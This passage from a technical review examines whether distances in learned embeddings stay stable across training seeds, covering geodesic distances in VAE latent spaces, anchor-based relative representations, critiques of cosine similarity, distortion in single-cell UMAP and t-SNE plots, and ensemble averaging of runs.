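The shortest path is a geodesic, and its length is the geodesic distance. An infinitesimal latent step dz has length √(dzᵀJᵀJ dz), where J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each latent coordinate. Geometers call JᵀJ the pullback metric because it brings the data space's measure of length back to the latent space.

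The distance along the half circle is 0.3π, or 0.94, from P to Q and the same from Q to R. Both runs give these numbers because their decoders trace the same arc at different speeds. From P to R, the distance is 1.88 along the curve and 1.62 in a straight line through the plane. The straight line crosses the inside of the half circle, where the model produces no points. Similarly, the straight line in pixel space between two photographs of faces passes through double exposures that don't look like any one person's face.

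To find the shortest path, Syrota and colleagues start from the straight line in the latent space and add a smooth bend that is zero at both ends. They adjust the bend by gradient descent to minimize the path's energy, which is half the sum of its squared speeds. The path with the least energy is also the shortest, and it has constant speed.

### The theorem and its conditions

Syrota and colleagues prove that geodesic distances are identifiable, so that any two models with the same data distribution must agree on them. The proof makes four assumptions beyond smoothness:

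- The latent space is bounded and includes its boundary. This is a technicality, since computers store only a limited range of numbers.
- The decoder is injective, meaning that two different latent vectors never produce the same output.
- Every small step in the latent space changes the output.
- All the decoders under comparison trace out the same surface.

Under these assumptions each decoder has an inverse on the surface, so A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a maps the first model's latent vectors to the second's, and f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z). A path in the first latent space and its image in the second therefore decode to the same series of outputs and have the same length. Since this holds for every path, the shortest path between two points also has the same length in both models.

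Angles, areas and volumes on the surface are identifiable for the same reason. Averages need more care, because a curved surface may have several equally good ones. On a globe, for example, every point on the equator is a midpoint between the poles. Identifiability alone does not make a distance useful, since a rule that puts any two different items at distance 1 would not change with retraining either. The geodesic distance is interesting because it also reflects how the data vary.

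A companion result shows that straight-line distances in the latent space can be identifiable only if the decoder's surface is flat, meaning that it could be unrolled without stretching, as a cylinder can. Flatness is not sufficient, though. The half circle in the example is flat in this sense, since any curve can be straightened, but only the first run's latent distances are proportional to lengths along it. A sphere can't be unrolled without stretching, which is why every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances. When a decoder's surface isn't flat, one therefore has to give up either identifiable distances or the easy computation of straight-line ones.

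The theorem covers only models that have learned exactly the same distribution. In practice, two runs learn slightly different distributions and their decoders trace slightly different surfaces, which breaks the last assumption. The theorem doesn't bound how much the distances can then differ, and the difference between exact and approximate agreement mattered a great deal for the linear identifiability theorem. The stability of geodesic distances between real runs therefore has to be measured.

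### Thirty seeds and a hundred pairs

Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different seeds, picked 100 random pairs of test items, and measured the distance between the two items in each pair in every model. For each pair they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its 30 distances divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes geodesic and straight-line distances comparable, since they have different scales.

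They did this with two kinds of model. The first was a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space and a decoder built to be injective, trained on three of the ten MNIST digits. It meets all the theorem's assumptions. The second was an ordinary VAE with 64 latent dimensions, trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Its decoder may not be injective, though they checked that small latent steps always change the output.

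In both cases the geodesic distances had smaller coefficients of variation on average, and the coefficients were also less spread out. To compare the two sets of coefficients, the paper reports a one-sided t-test:

| | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| t | −8.64 | −22.33 |
| p-value | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The p-value of 1.00 comes from Syrota and colleagues' choice of null hypothesis. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as unfavourable to the null hypothesis as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually make the null hypothesis the claim they hope to reject, so a p-value of 1.00 normally means that a study found nothing. Syrota and colleagues instead chose the claim they believe, that geodesic distances vary less. The data fit this claim completely, so the p-value is as high as it can be. But a test cannot confirm its own null hypothesis, so the p-value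 alone is weak support for the claim.

The evidence is the t statistic, which is the difference between the two average coefficients divided by its standard error. A value of −8.64 means the geodesic average is 8.64 standard errors below the straight-line average. If the null and alternative hypotheses had their usual roles, the p-value would be far below one in a billion for both models.

That figure assumes 100 independent measurements, but the 100 pairs are not independent because they all come from the same 30 models. If one run stretches part of its latent space, many pairs change together. Measuring 10,000 pairs in the same models would make t about ten times larger without any new training runs. The effect size is more informative. For 100 pairs, the t values imply a gap of about one standard deviation on MNIST and roughly two to three on CelebA, so the advantage of geodesic distances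 is probably real even if the test overstates its certainty.

The comparison is also complicated by the use of eight decoders per model instead of one, which can steady a geodesic distance but has no effect on a straight-line one. In addition, the coefficient of variation rises if the whole latent space is uniformly larger in some runs than in others, even though this scaling doesn't change any point's nearest neighbours. The experiment therefore shows that individual geodesic distances vary less from run to run than straight-line ones, but it did not measure how many nearest neighbours stay the same.

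### Objections to the geodesic distance

The geodesic distance depends on how one measures distance between outputs. If that measure is arbitrary, the method has only moved the arbitrary choice elsewhere. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, which makes the choice easier, and that stating the choice openly makes an analysis more transparent. They also use the measure only for tiny steps along the surface. This answer works well for gene activity or physical measurements but less well for photographs, where shifting a picture of narrow stripes by one stripe changes nearly every pixel but hardly changes what a person sees. Two runs that use the same measure will agree, but the resulting distance may not reflect the differences people care about.

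Geodesic distances also take longer to compute. A straight-line distance takes one subtraction per dimension, while each geodesic distance requires its own optimization, so a full RDM for 1,000 items would need 499,500 optimizations. Syrota and colleagues consider the extra computation worthwhile in scientific work, where a wrong distance can mislead.

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, propose decoding a few points along the straight latent line and measuring the decoded path, without searching for a shorter one. On 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, eight steps were enough for a rank correlation above 0.99 with the optimized values. But this method doesn't guarantee that two runs with the same surface will give the same distance. A line that is straight in one run's latent space is generally curved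 in another's, so the two runs may measure different routes. Yu and colleagues note that the approximation can also get worse far from the training data, where the latent space may curve strongly. Optimized paths can also be unreliable there, because with a single decoder they can leave the region that the data cover.

Injectivity is the assumption that ordinary networks break most often. If a decoder gives the same image for two distant latent vectors, every path between them may still have a positive length, so the distance between two identical outputs would be positive. Another run might use only one vector for that image, making the distance zero. Normalizing flows and diffusion models have injective decoders, but VAEs in general don't. Syrota and colleagues point to the CelebA result as a sign that the method works anyway, and hope that a weaker condition will be enough for a proof.

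The method also needs a decoder, and many of the embeddings discussed so far, such as those from word2vec or an image classifier, don't have one that maps back to the data. One can train a small decoder on top of a finished network, as Yu and colleagues did, but then the meaning of the distance depends on the decoder's task.

### Describing items by their anchors

A simpler proposal discards coordinates but keeps angles. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a fixed set of training items, the anchors a₁ to a_K, and replace each embedding x by its cosine similarities to them:

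r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_K)).

The new vector is the same after any rotation, reflection or uniform scaling of the embedding, so it solves the problem of coordinates if retraining preserves the angles between items.

In the rectangle of four animals, rotation leaves the lion's relative representation unchanged, but flattening changes it. With the cat and the dog as anchors and each embedding centred, the lion's relative representation is (−0.6, −1) in both the first run and the rotated run. In the flattened run it is (0.6, −1), so the lion has changed from quite unlike the cat to quite like it.

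Moschella and colleagues support the assumption with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Several training runs on MNIST produced latent spaces that looked like rotated copies of one another. In the classifiers that Mehrer and colleagues trained, however, cosine distances agreed less between seeds in deeper layers.

The main test was stitching, which joins the encoder of one run to the decoder of another without further training. With five seeds on each of four image collections, the average reconstruction error was:

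| Autoencoder's latent vectors | Encoder and decoder from the same run | From different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| Relative to anchors | 2.78 | 8.16 |

Anchors make parts from different runs compatible, but they reduce accuracy somewhat within a single run, and the error still triples when the parts come from different runs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) restates the method as a way to connect models across seeds, architectures and languages. The method requires the same anchor items, or matching ones such as translated sentences, in every model.

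Two models can have interchangeable parts and still place different items near each other. Moschella and colleagues compared word2vec with fastText on about 20,000 words, using 300 anchors. Relative representations nearly always matched each word with itself across the two models. But a word's two lists of ten neighbours had only roughly half their entries in common, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other. Moschella and colleagues describe these figures as the share of neighbourhoods that match exactly, which isn't what Jaccard similarity measures. The two models had also learned from different texts, so the seed isn't the only cause of the difference.

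Moschella and colleagues suggested replacing cosine similarity with geodesic distance, and Yu and colleagues did so using their shortcut. For pairs of autoencoders with different initial weights, the geodesic version was better than the cosine version at matching an image's vector in one run to its vector in the other. It needed few anchors and depended less on the choice of anchors.

The researchers then compared large pretrained image networks of different designs, training a decoder because these networks have none. In the table below, retrieval is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct image's position in the list of candidates, so a perfect score is 1. Stitching is the accuracy of a classifier trained on one network's relative representations and used on another's.

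| Measure of closeness to the anchors | Retrieval, CIFAR-10 | Retrieval, ImageNet | Stitching, CIFAR-10 | Stitching, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Geodesic, decoder that predicts categories | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Geodesic, decoder that tells every image apart | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

With the category decoder, the ten-category CIFAR-10 networks agreed very well on an image's category but hardly at all on which image it was. The choice of output space therefore determines which differences between items the distance can capture, as expected from the first objection to geodesics.

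### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Relative representations rely on cosine similarity, which is also the usual measure in search engines and recommendation systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that for some models it can take almost any value. Their models recommend films or other items. X is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and training looks for two smaller tables A and B such that XABᵀ is close to X. The rows of B are the item embeddings. Training also penalizes large weights, and there are two common ways to do it:

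- penalize the product, by adding λ‖ABᵀ‖² to the loss;
- penalize the parts, by adding λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²).

When the penalty is on the product ABᵀ, the loss depends only on that product, so one can stretch the item embeddings and compensate in A, as in the softmax models. If the tables are large enough, one choice of stretch gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, while another gives the same items a varied pattern of similarities. Both choices give the same loss, so the result depends on incidental details of training, such as the initial weights.

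The penalty on the parts removes this freedom and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines measure similarity well. The penalty on the product makes the cosines arbitrary, but it gave better predictions on new data.

They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, and plotted the cosines under several reasonable scalings. The plots looked very different. One of their remedies is to compare items or users through the predictions XABᵀ, which the loss does determine, instead of through the embeddings. This resembles the geodesic approach. Another remedy is to train with cosine similarity from the start.

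*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training objective. Requiring every item vector to have length 1 during training removes the freedom to stretch an axis, because stretching would change the lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, since the stretching has already changed the angles. On vectors of length 1, cosine and straight-line distance give the same ranking of neighbours, because 1 − cos(x, y) = ½‖x − y‖². Many modern embedding methods normalize during training, so the critique applies mainly to older recommendation systems and to networks trained on unnormalized dot products.

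The proof has a small gap, because it does not cover cases where stretching one axis and shrinking another leaves every item's length unchanged. For example, four items at the corners of a square on the unit circle can move to the corners of a narrower rectangle on the same circle, which changes the angles between them. With many items in general positions no such stretch exists, so the conclusion holds for almost any real collection. The larger limitation is that unit length removes only one source of disagreement. In the shuffled circle of clusters described earlier, neighbours still differ between models even if every embedding has length 1.

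*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) acknowledges that ordinary pretraining doesn't determine cosine similarity in language models, but argues that cosine similarity still tracks meaning because gradient descent tends to produce a nearly Euclidean arrangement. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a particular text encoder. According to its title, the deciding property is anisotropy, which is how unevenly the vectors spread over the possible directions.

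### Reading distances in a picture

In single-cell genomics, researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. They usually show the result as a plot with one dot per cell, made by UMAP or t-SNE, both of which try to keep neighbours together. Readers judge from the plot which kinds of cells are related.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that such plots are too distorted even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full data. The Jaccard similarity was usually below 0.3, which means that fewer than half the neighbours were shared. They also ranked the cell types by distance from one another, and the rankings in the plot had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full data.

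Some distortion is unavoidable when cells are plotted on a flat page. In one set of mouse embryo cells, Chari and Pachter found over 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which every pair was about equally far apart, but at most three points on a flat page can be equally far apart. They calculated that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells within 20% of their original values would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

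To show how little a plot's shape means, one study trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. The resulting plot preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion drawn from it, because both measures behind it concern distances, which UMAP and t-SNE aren't designed to preserve. They instead used each cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot to predict its type. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time for UMAP and t-SNE, and less than 62% for the elephant and for a plot of the first two principal components. The type labels came from clustering the same data, which could bias the test towards plots that show clusters, so they repeated it on simulated cells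 with known types and got the same ranking.

The two sides' measurements are compatible. Lause and colleagues also found that fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the full data remained its neighbours in the plot. The plots mostly replace a cell's neighbours with other cells of the same type, much as image classifiers from different seeds agreed on categories but not on individual pictures. Both sides advise against calculating anything from the plotted positions, but they disagree about whether scientists should look at the plots to form hypotheses.

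The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich, Kobak and colleagues, 2025) supports careful use of such plots. It cites a plot of research abstracts that revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. Any such finding needs a separate test on the full data. Theory has since given the critics more support. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) studies how t-SNE misrepresents its input, and cites a proof that any embedding in a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods in almost all data sets. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a tool for displaying the distortion in a plot, and calls these embedding methods controversial.

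Syrota and colleagues write that identifiable latent distances could have prevented the dispute, which is only partly true. With identifiable distances, biologists could compare cell types without reading a plot, and two laboratories that had learned the same distribution would get the same numbers. But if the distances are measured along a curved surface, no flat plot can show all of them correctly.

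## What does averaging over an ensemble correct, and what does it leave?

Geodesic distances need a decoder, and most embeddings don't have one. A remedy that works for any embedding is to train the network several times and average the results. Averaging reduces chance differences between runs. It can't correct an error common to every run, and if the runs reached different solutions, their average may describe none of them. The result also depends on whether one averages coordinates, distances or outputs.

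### What goes wrong with raw coordinates

Suppose the earlier rectangle of four animals is centred on the origin, and a second run produces its mirror image, flipped top to bottom.

| Animal | First run | Mirrored run | Average of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (−0.5, −1) | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 0) |
| dog | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| lion | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.5, −1) | (−0.5, 0) |
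| wolf | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0) |

The cat is at distance 2 from the lion in both runs, but averaging the representations puts them at the same point, and it does the same to the dog and the wolf. Averaging the two distances instead gives the correct distance, (2 + 2) / 2 = 2.

Averaging does less damage if the runs differ by a random rotation in hundreds of dimensions. A vector and its rotated copy are then nearly perpendicular, so averaging two runs shrinks every distance by a factor of about √2 and roughly preserves the proportions between distances. But the seed noise shrinks by the same factor, so the average is no more accurate than either run.

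Matching coordinates by number does not work in real networks. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained an 18-layer image network with three seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They correlated each of the 512 dimensions of its last hidden layer with the same-numbered dimension in another run, and the average reliability was 0.003.

### Averaging the distances

The simplest valid method is to compute one RDM per run and average the RDMs cell by cell. This needs no alignment, because rotations and reflections don't affect distances, but it assumes that the runs share a scale. If we average the original rectangle with the flattened one, the cat is at distance 1 from the dog and 1.25 from the lion. The dog remains its nearest neighbour only because the original rectangle is larger and so has more weight in the average. If we first divide each run's distances by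 their mean, the cat is 0.86 from both, although in each run it is closer to one than the other.

The averaged table may not match the distances between any set of points in Euclidean space, whatever its dimension. In the unscaled average, the diagonals of the figure are 1.68 and its sides are 1 and 1.25. The squared diagonals of a four-sided figure in Euclidean space never add up to more than its squared sides, but here the sums are 5.63 and 5.13. Averaging the squared distances avoids this problem because it is equivalent to concatenating the runs' vectors and dividing by the square root of the number of runs. Bagging concatenates the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders in a similar way.

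If the distance between two items has variance v across independent runs, the sum of k such distances has variance kv. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so the average has variance v/k. Averaging four runs therefore halves the standard deviation.

Li and Ni express the same effect as reliability, the share of the variation between items that would reappear in a new run. If one run has reliability ρ, the average of k runs has

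ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In the last layer of All-CNN-C, the distances from two runs correlated at about 0.66. By this formula, the average of ten such runs has a reliability of 0.95, so two separate ten-run averages should correlate at about 0.95.

Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, asked people which pictures looked most alike and fitted embeddings to the answers. Embeddings trained from different initial weights could fit the answers equally well and still have qualitatively different structures, so Roads and Love always trained three and averaged their similarities. When they fitted two embeddings to the same answers, the similarities correlated at 0.81 for a set of 1,000 images and 0.62 for a set of 50,000. The smaller set had about 25 judgements per image and the larger about 8, which may explain the gap.

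### Noise makes distances too long

Averaging distances has a flaw that more runs don't cure. Suppose that all the runs share one coordinate system, and write the difference between two items' vectors in run s as δ + εₛ. Here δ is the difference between their average positions, and εₛ is the run's own deviation, which averages to zero. The squared distance in that run is

|δ + εₛ|² = |δ|² + 2δ·εₛ + |εₛ|².

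Over many runs the middle term averages to zero, but the last term doesn't, because a square is never negative. The expected squared distance is therefore

|δ|² + the variance of ε, summed over all dimensions.

For example, suppose the true distance is 1 and the difference has a noise variance of 0.02 in each of 100 dimensions. The expected squared distance is 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3, so the root-mean-square distance is √3, or about 1.73. The table compares this method with averaging the aligned vectors, which divides the noise term by the number of runs. Its values are calculated for Gaussian noise and perfect alignment.

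| Runs | Average of the squared distances (± standard deviation) | Its square root | Distance between the averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 ± 0.40 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 3.00 ± 0.28 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 3.00 ± 0.13 | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 3.00 ± 0.06 | 1.73 | 1.02 |

With more runs, the average of the squared distances gets closer to 3, not 1. Averaging plain distances has nearly the same flaw and ends up near 1.73, the square root of 3.

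If noise added the same amount to every squared distance, the distances would keep their order but differ less. True gaps of 0, 1 and 2 would appear as 1.41, 1.73 and 2.45. Uneven noise does more harm. Two pairs with the same true gap of 1 would appear at distances of 1.22 and 2.45 if their noise variances were 0.005 and 0.05 per dimension. An item whose position varies a lot between runs can therefore look far from every other item.

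Neuroscientists know this problem from noisy brain recordings. *Representational models* attributes the bias to squaring and summing noise terms, and *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* notes that the estimated distance is positive even when the true distance is zero. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that uneven noise adds false structure to the RDM.

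The remedy in all three is cross-validation. The difference between two items is measured in two independent recordings, and the estimate is the dot product of the two measurements, (δ + ε₁)·(δ + ε₂). Since the noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent, every term containing them averages to zero and only |δ|² remains. A single estimate can be negative, and if the true difference δ is zero, the estimates scatter evenly around zero.

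Two recordings of one brain can share the same measurement channels, but two training runs have unrelated coordinates, so one must align them before taking the dot product. For k aligned runs, the average over all pairs of runs is

(kA − B) / (k − 1),

where A is the squared distance between the averaged vectors and B is the average of the squared distances. With two runs in the example above, A is 2 and B is 3 on average, so the formula gives the correct value of 1.

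Li and Ni show how much independent copies can help. They simulated moving points and used noisy records of their positions to estimate how strongly each step continued the previous one. An error in one recorded position changes two successive steps in opposite directions, so the motion seems to keep reversing. With a single record per path, the estimates were off by 0.44 on average, although the true values lay between −0.2 and 0.6. Averaging many of these estimates would not have removed the error. When they instead paired each step in one record with the next step in a second, independent record and corrected for the remaining noise, the error fell to 0.0007.

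### Aligning the runs first

Before averaging vectors, one rotates or reflects each run to match the others as closely as possible. This works well only if the runs differ mainly by a rotation or reflection. According to *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025), an orthogonal map can bring two models' vectors close together if the models produce approximately the same dot product for every pair of items. The original and flattened rectangles don't meet this condition. The best alignment leaves them where they are, and their average is a rectangle 1 wide and 1.25 high, a compromise between the two.

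In the CIFAR-100 networks that Li and Ni trained, alignment by rotation raised the average reliability of a dimension from 0.003 to 0.813. They fitted the rotation on half of the test images and measured reliability on the other half. The split matters because an alignment also fits noise in the images it uses, which makes the runs look more alike than they are. The distances between images had nearly the same reliability, 0.823, so the remaining disagreement is in how the images are arranged, and no rotation can remove it.

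In the largest test on word embeddings, a master's thesis titled *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText 128 times each on Wikipedia in six languages. Aligning all the runs to one randomly chosen run added more variation than averaging removed, so Rettenmeier averaged the runs in pairs, then averaged the results in pairs, repeating this until one embedding was left.

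Averaging two runs reduced the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between two words by a factor of 1.28 to 1.39, close to the √2 (1.41) expected from averaging two independent numbers. The similarities also rose by 1% to 22% on average. The average of two vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they point the same way, and scaling it back to length 1 raises the cosines.

This increase, which Rettenmeier calls a bias, may partly correct for the distance that seed noise adds between words. Suppose 80% of the squared length of every word's vector is common to all runs and 20% is seed noise. If the common parts of two words have a cosine of 0.6, the words have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in a single run. Averaging two runs halves the noise, which gives 0.48 / 0.9 = 0.53, and averaging many runs brings the cosine close to 0.6.

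The averaged embeddings agreed better with one another. Two separate averages of 32 English runs shared 14 of the 15 nearest neighbours of "momentum", the only example the thesis works through. Averages of eight runs also tended to do better than single runs on analogy questions, such as "man is to king as woman is to what?". GloVe's score rose by 1.1 to 6.4 points in all six languages, and word2vec's rose by at most 1.8 points in five of them. FastText's score rose by 8.1 points in Finnish but fell by 3.9 in Chinese. Rettenmeier suggests averaging fastText's vectors for short letter sequences instead of its word vectors.

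### Averaging only the outputs

One can also average the runs' outputs, such as a classifier's category probabilities, instead of their vectors. Each category means the same thing in every run, so the outputs need no alignment. But this method produces no common embedding and loses any differences between items that don't affect the outputs.

Rettenmeier compared both approaches on a competition task of ranking words by how much their meaning had changed between two historical periods. The table gives the correlation with human rankings, averaged over four languages. "Shuffled" and "resampled" correspond to the shuffled and bootstrap settings of Antoniak and Mimno.

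| Method | Text | One run | Aligned average of 32 runs | Average of 32 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | shuffled | 0.487 | 0.483 | 0.491 |
| word2vec | resampled | 0.467 | 0.465 | 0.485 |
| GloVe | shuffled | 0.258 | 0.241 | 0.267 |
| GloVe | resampled | 0.223 | 0.311 | 0.275 |
| fastText | shuffled | 0.431 | 0.471 | 0.458 |
| fastText | resampled | 0.408 | 0.483 | 0.448 |

Averaging the results beat a typical single run in every row, sometimes only slightly. Aligning and averaging the vectors gave the largest gains but was slightly worse than a single run in three rows. The competition used only 30 to 50 words per language, so the smallest differences mean little.

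### One encoder and several decoders

For models with a decoder, there is a way to avoid alignment altogether. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, trained one encoder together with several decoders:

1. Start with one encoder and S decoders, each with its own random initial weights.
2. For each batch of examples, pick one of the decoders at random.
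3. Take a training step that updates the encoder and the chosen decoder.

All the decoders learn to read the same latent space, so one can compare their outputs for a given latent vector directly. To measure distances, the researchers average the pullback metric JᵀJ over the decoders. This expected metric is

E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + Cov(J),

where J is again the matrix of rates at which the outputs change. The covariance term is the same noise inflation as before, applied to a tiny step, but here it is useful. Decoders disagree most in regions with little training data, so the extra term makes paths through those regions longer, and the shortest paths stay near the data. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses the same averaged metric, with a small constant added to the diagonal.

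In practice, a program adds up squared differences between the outputs at successive points on a path. For neighbouring points with outputs x₁ and x₂, the expected value over the decoders is

E|x₂ − x₁|² = |E[x₂] − E[x₁]|² + tr Σ₁₁ + tr Σ₂₂ − 2 tr Σ₁₂.

Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ measure how much the decoders disagree at each point, and the cross-covariance Σ₁₂ measures how much their deviations at the two points vary together. A decoder whose output is too bright at one point is usually too bright at the next, so subtracting the last term cancels most of the disagreement. For example, if the first three terms are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 and we subtract a last term of 0.07, the total is 0.02.

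The researchers drop the last term, which raises the total in this example to 0.09. With the full formula, their shortest paths followed the data less closely than they had hoped. They suspect that decoders trained on the same examples disagree too little and so understate the uncertainty. They also note that in Gaussian processes, a type of model with well-understood uncertainty, the cross-covariance fades as two points move apart. To leave out the term, the program can draw a decoder separately for each end of a step.

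With the term dropped, even a path that never moves has a positive total, because two decoders usually give different outputs for the same latent vector. The program therefore minimizes a mixture of path length and a penalty for uncertainty, and the balance between them depends on how many points the path has. The theorem that geodesic distances are identifiable doesn't cover this mixture.

To test the method, Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg trained models with 30 seeds and measured the distances between 100 fixed pairs of test items. They compared the coefficients of variation with those of the most popular earlier method, which uses a special network to increase uncertainty away from the data. As in the 2025 study by Syrota and colleagues, p-values near 1 correspond to a strong result.

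| Data | Latent dimensions | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | 2 | −16.83 | 1.000 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 2 | −16.29 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 2 | −15.34 | 1.000 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 50 | −6.47 | 0.999 |

The ensemble's distances varied less in every case. Dividing each paired t-value by √100 gives the ensemble's advantage in standard deviations of the paired differences, about 1.5 to 1.7 in two dimensions and 0.65 in fifty. As before, the t-values overstate the certainty because of the shared models. The rival method also used geodesic distances, so the test doesn't show how much several decoders improve on one.

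### Errors that every run shares

The expected squared error of an average of k runs is b² + v/k, where v is the variance between runs and b is the bias, the error that remains after averaging infinitely many of them. If b is 0.3 and v is 0.16, the expected squared error is 0.25 for one run and 0.106 for an average of ten, and adding more runs can't bring it below 0.09.

All the runs in an ensemble use the same data, design and training objective, and each of these can cause errors that averaging doesn't remove. For example, fastText runs all tend to place words with similar spellings together, so their average does too. If the training text covers a subject badly, every run learns from the same poor coverage.

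Shared errors are also hard to notice, so close agreement between runs doesn't show that they are right. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained an ensemble on an artificial curve that swings rapidly at one end. All the networks missed that part of the curve in a similar way. They barely disagreed there, so the ensemble's uncertainty was low where its error was large. The networks also predicted how noisy the data were, and their noise estimates included this error.

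*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found the same limit in networks that predict quantities for particle collisions. An ensemble couldn't remove the networks' bias, and only making the networks more expressive reduced it much. Averaging also didn't reduce the effect of noise in the training data, because every network had learned from the same noisy data.

Training on different data would also have changed the result, and an ensemble that varies only the seed doesn't measure by how much. This may matter less for predictions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separated the two sources of variation in several deep learning tasks and found that randomness in training appeared to cause most of it. But Antoniak and Mimno's bootstrap runs showed that the choice of documents also mattered for word embeddings trained on small collections. Resampling the data for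 each run captures both sources of variation but doesn't remove the bias.

### Whether the average describes any network

An average can be very stable and still resemble none of the runs. Addition modulo 7, with its three possible orders around a circle (k = 1, 2 or 3), gives an extreme case. On a circle of radius 1, the squared distance between the numbers a and b is

2 − 2 cos(2πk(a − b)/7).

For any two different numbers, the cosines for the three values of k add up to −1/2. If a third of the runs choose each order, the average squared distance is 2 + 1/3 for every pair, so all seven numbers are equally far apart in the average even though each run arranges them in a clear circle. Aligning the runs first doesn't help, because every rotation matches circles of different frequencies equally badly. Averaging the outputs still gives the right sum, since every run does. In the networks that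 Yao and colleagues trained, the frequency did change from seed to seed, so this can happen in practice.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman describe the same problem for predictions, where the average of many models need not be a model of the same kind. For example, a decision stump is a rule with a single yes-or-no question, but averaging many stumps can give something as complex as a full decision tree.

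In image networks the average is a better guide to individual runs. If two runs correlate at r, a single run correlates with the average of very many runs at about √r. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, this gives √0.66, or 0.81, for distances between individual images, and 0.97 for distances between category centres. The average therefore describes how almost any run arranges the categories, but is less accurate for individual images.

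Calling the differences between runs "noise" can mislead. A brain recording adds measurement noise to the brain's own pattern, but a trained network's vectors are exact, so its deviation from the average is a real property of that network. If a search engine uses one run in which two items are 1.73 apart, its results depend on 1.73. The gap of 1 matters to someone who wants to know what the data and training procedure produce regardless of the seed. Li and Ni likewise define the target of their measurements as an average over seeds that may have found different solutions.

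The alternative is to pick one typical run. In *VICE*, Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) fitted embeddings to people's choices of the odd one out among three items, using 20 random initializations. To compare their method with an older one, SPoSE, they used each method's median-error run. Both methods forbid negative coordinates, which rules out most rotations, so the researchers could match the dimensions of different runs directly. They counted a dimension as reproducible if it correlated above 0.8 with its best match in the other runs.

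| Items | VICE: dimensions (± standard deviation) | VICE: reproducible | SPoSE: dimensions (± standard deviation) | SPoSE: reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 44 ± 1.6 | 87% | 52 ± 1.8 | 81% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 21 ± 0.8 | 77% | 22 ± 1.5 | 72% |
| 36 foods | 5 ± 1.0 | 87% | 16 ± 1.0 | 63% |

VICE's advantage in reproducibility was statistically significant for the objects and the foods but not for the adjectives. Even with VICE, 13% to 23% of the dimensions had no close match, and the number of dimensions varied between runs, so an average over runs would have to leave some dimensions out or mix unrelated ones. The run with the median error is a solution that training reached, but it has its own quirks, and its arrangement isn't guaranteed to be typical. Choosing the run whose distances correlate best with the averaged distances would be a more direct way to find a typical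 arrangement. If the runs fall into separate groups, as they do in modular addition, choosing one from each group is better.

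## How many runs are enough, and what does a reported standard deviation show?

How many runs are enough depends on the quantity being measured. In the studies below, five runs were enough for some quantities, while others were still changing after 50. A standard deviation across seeds shows how far single runs typically lie from their average. It doesn't show how precise the average is, and it often comes from so few runs that it is only a rough estimate.

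### Four numbers after a plus-minus sign

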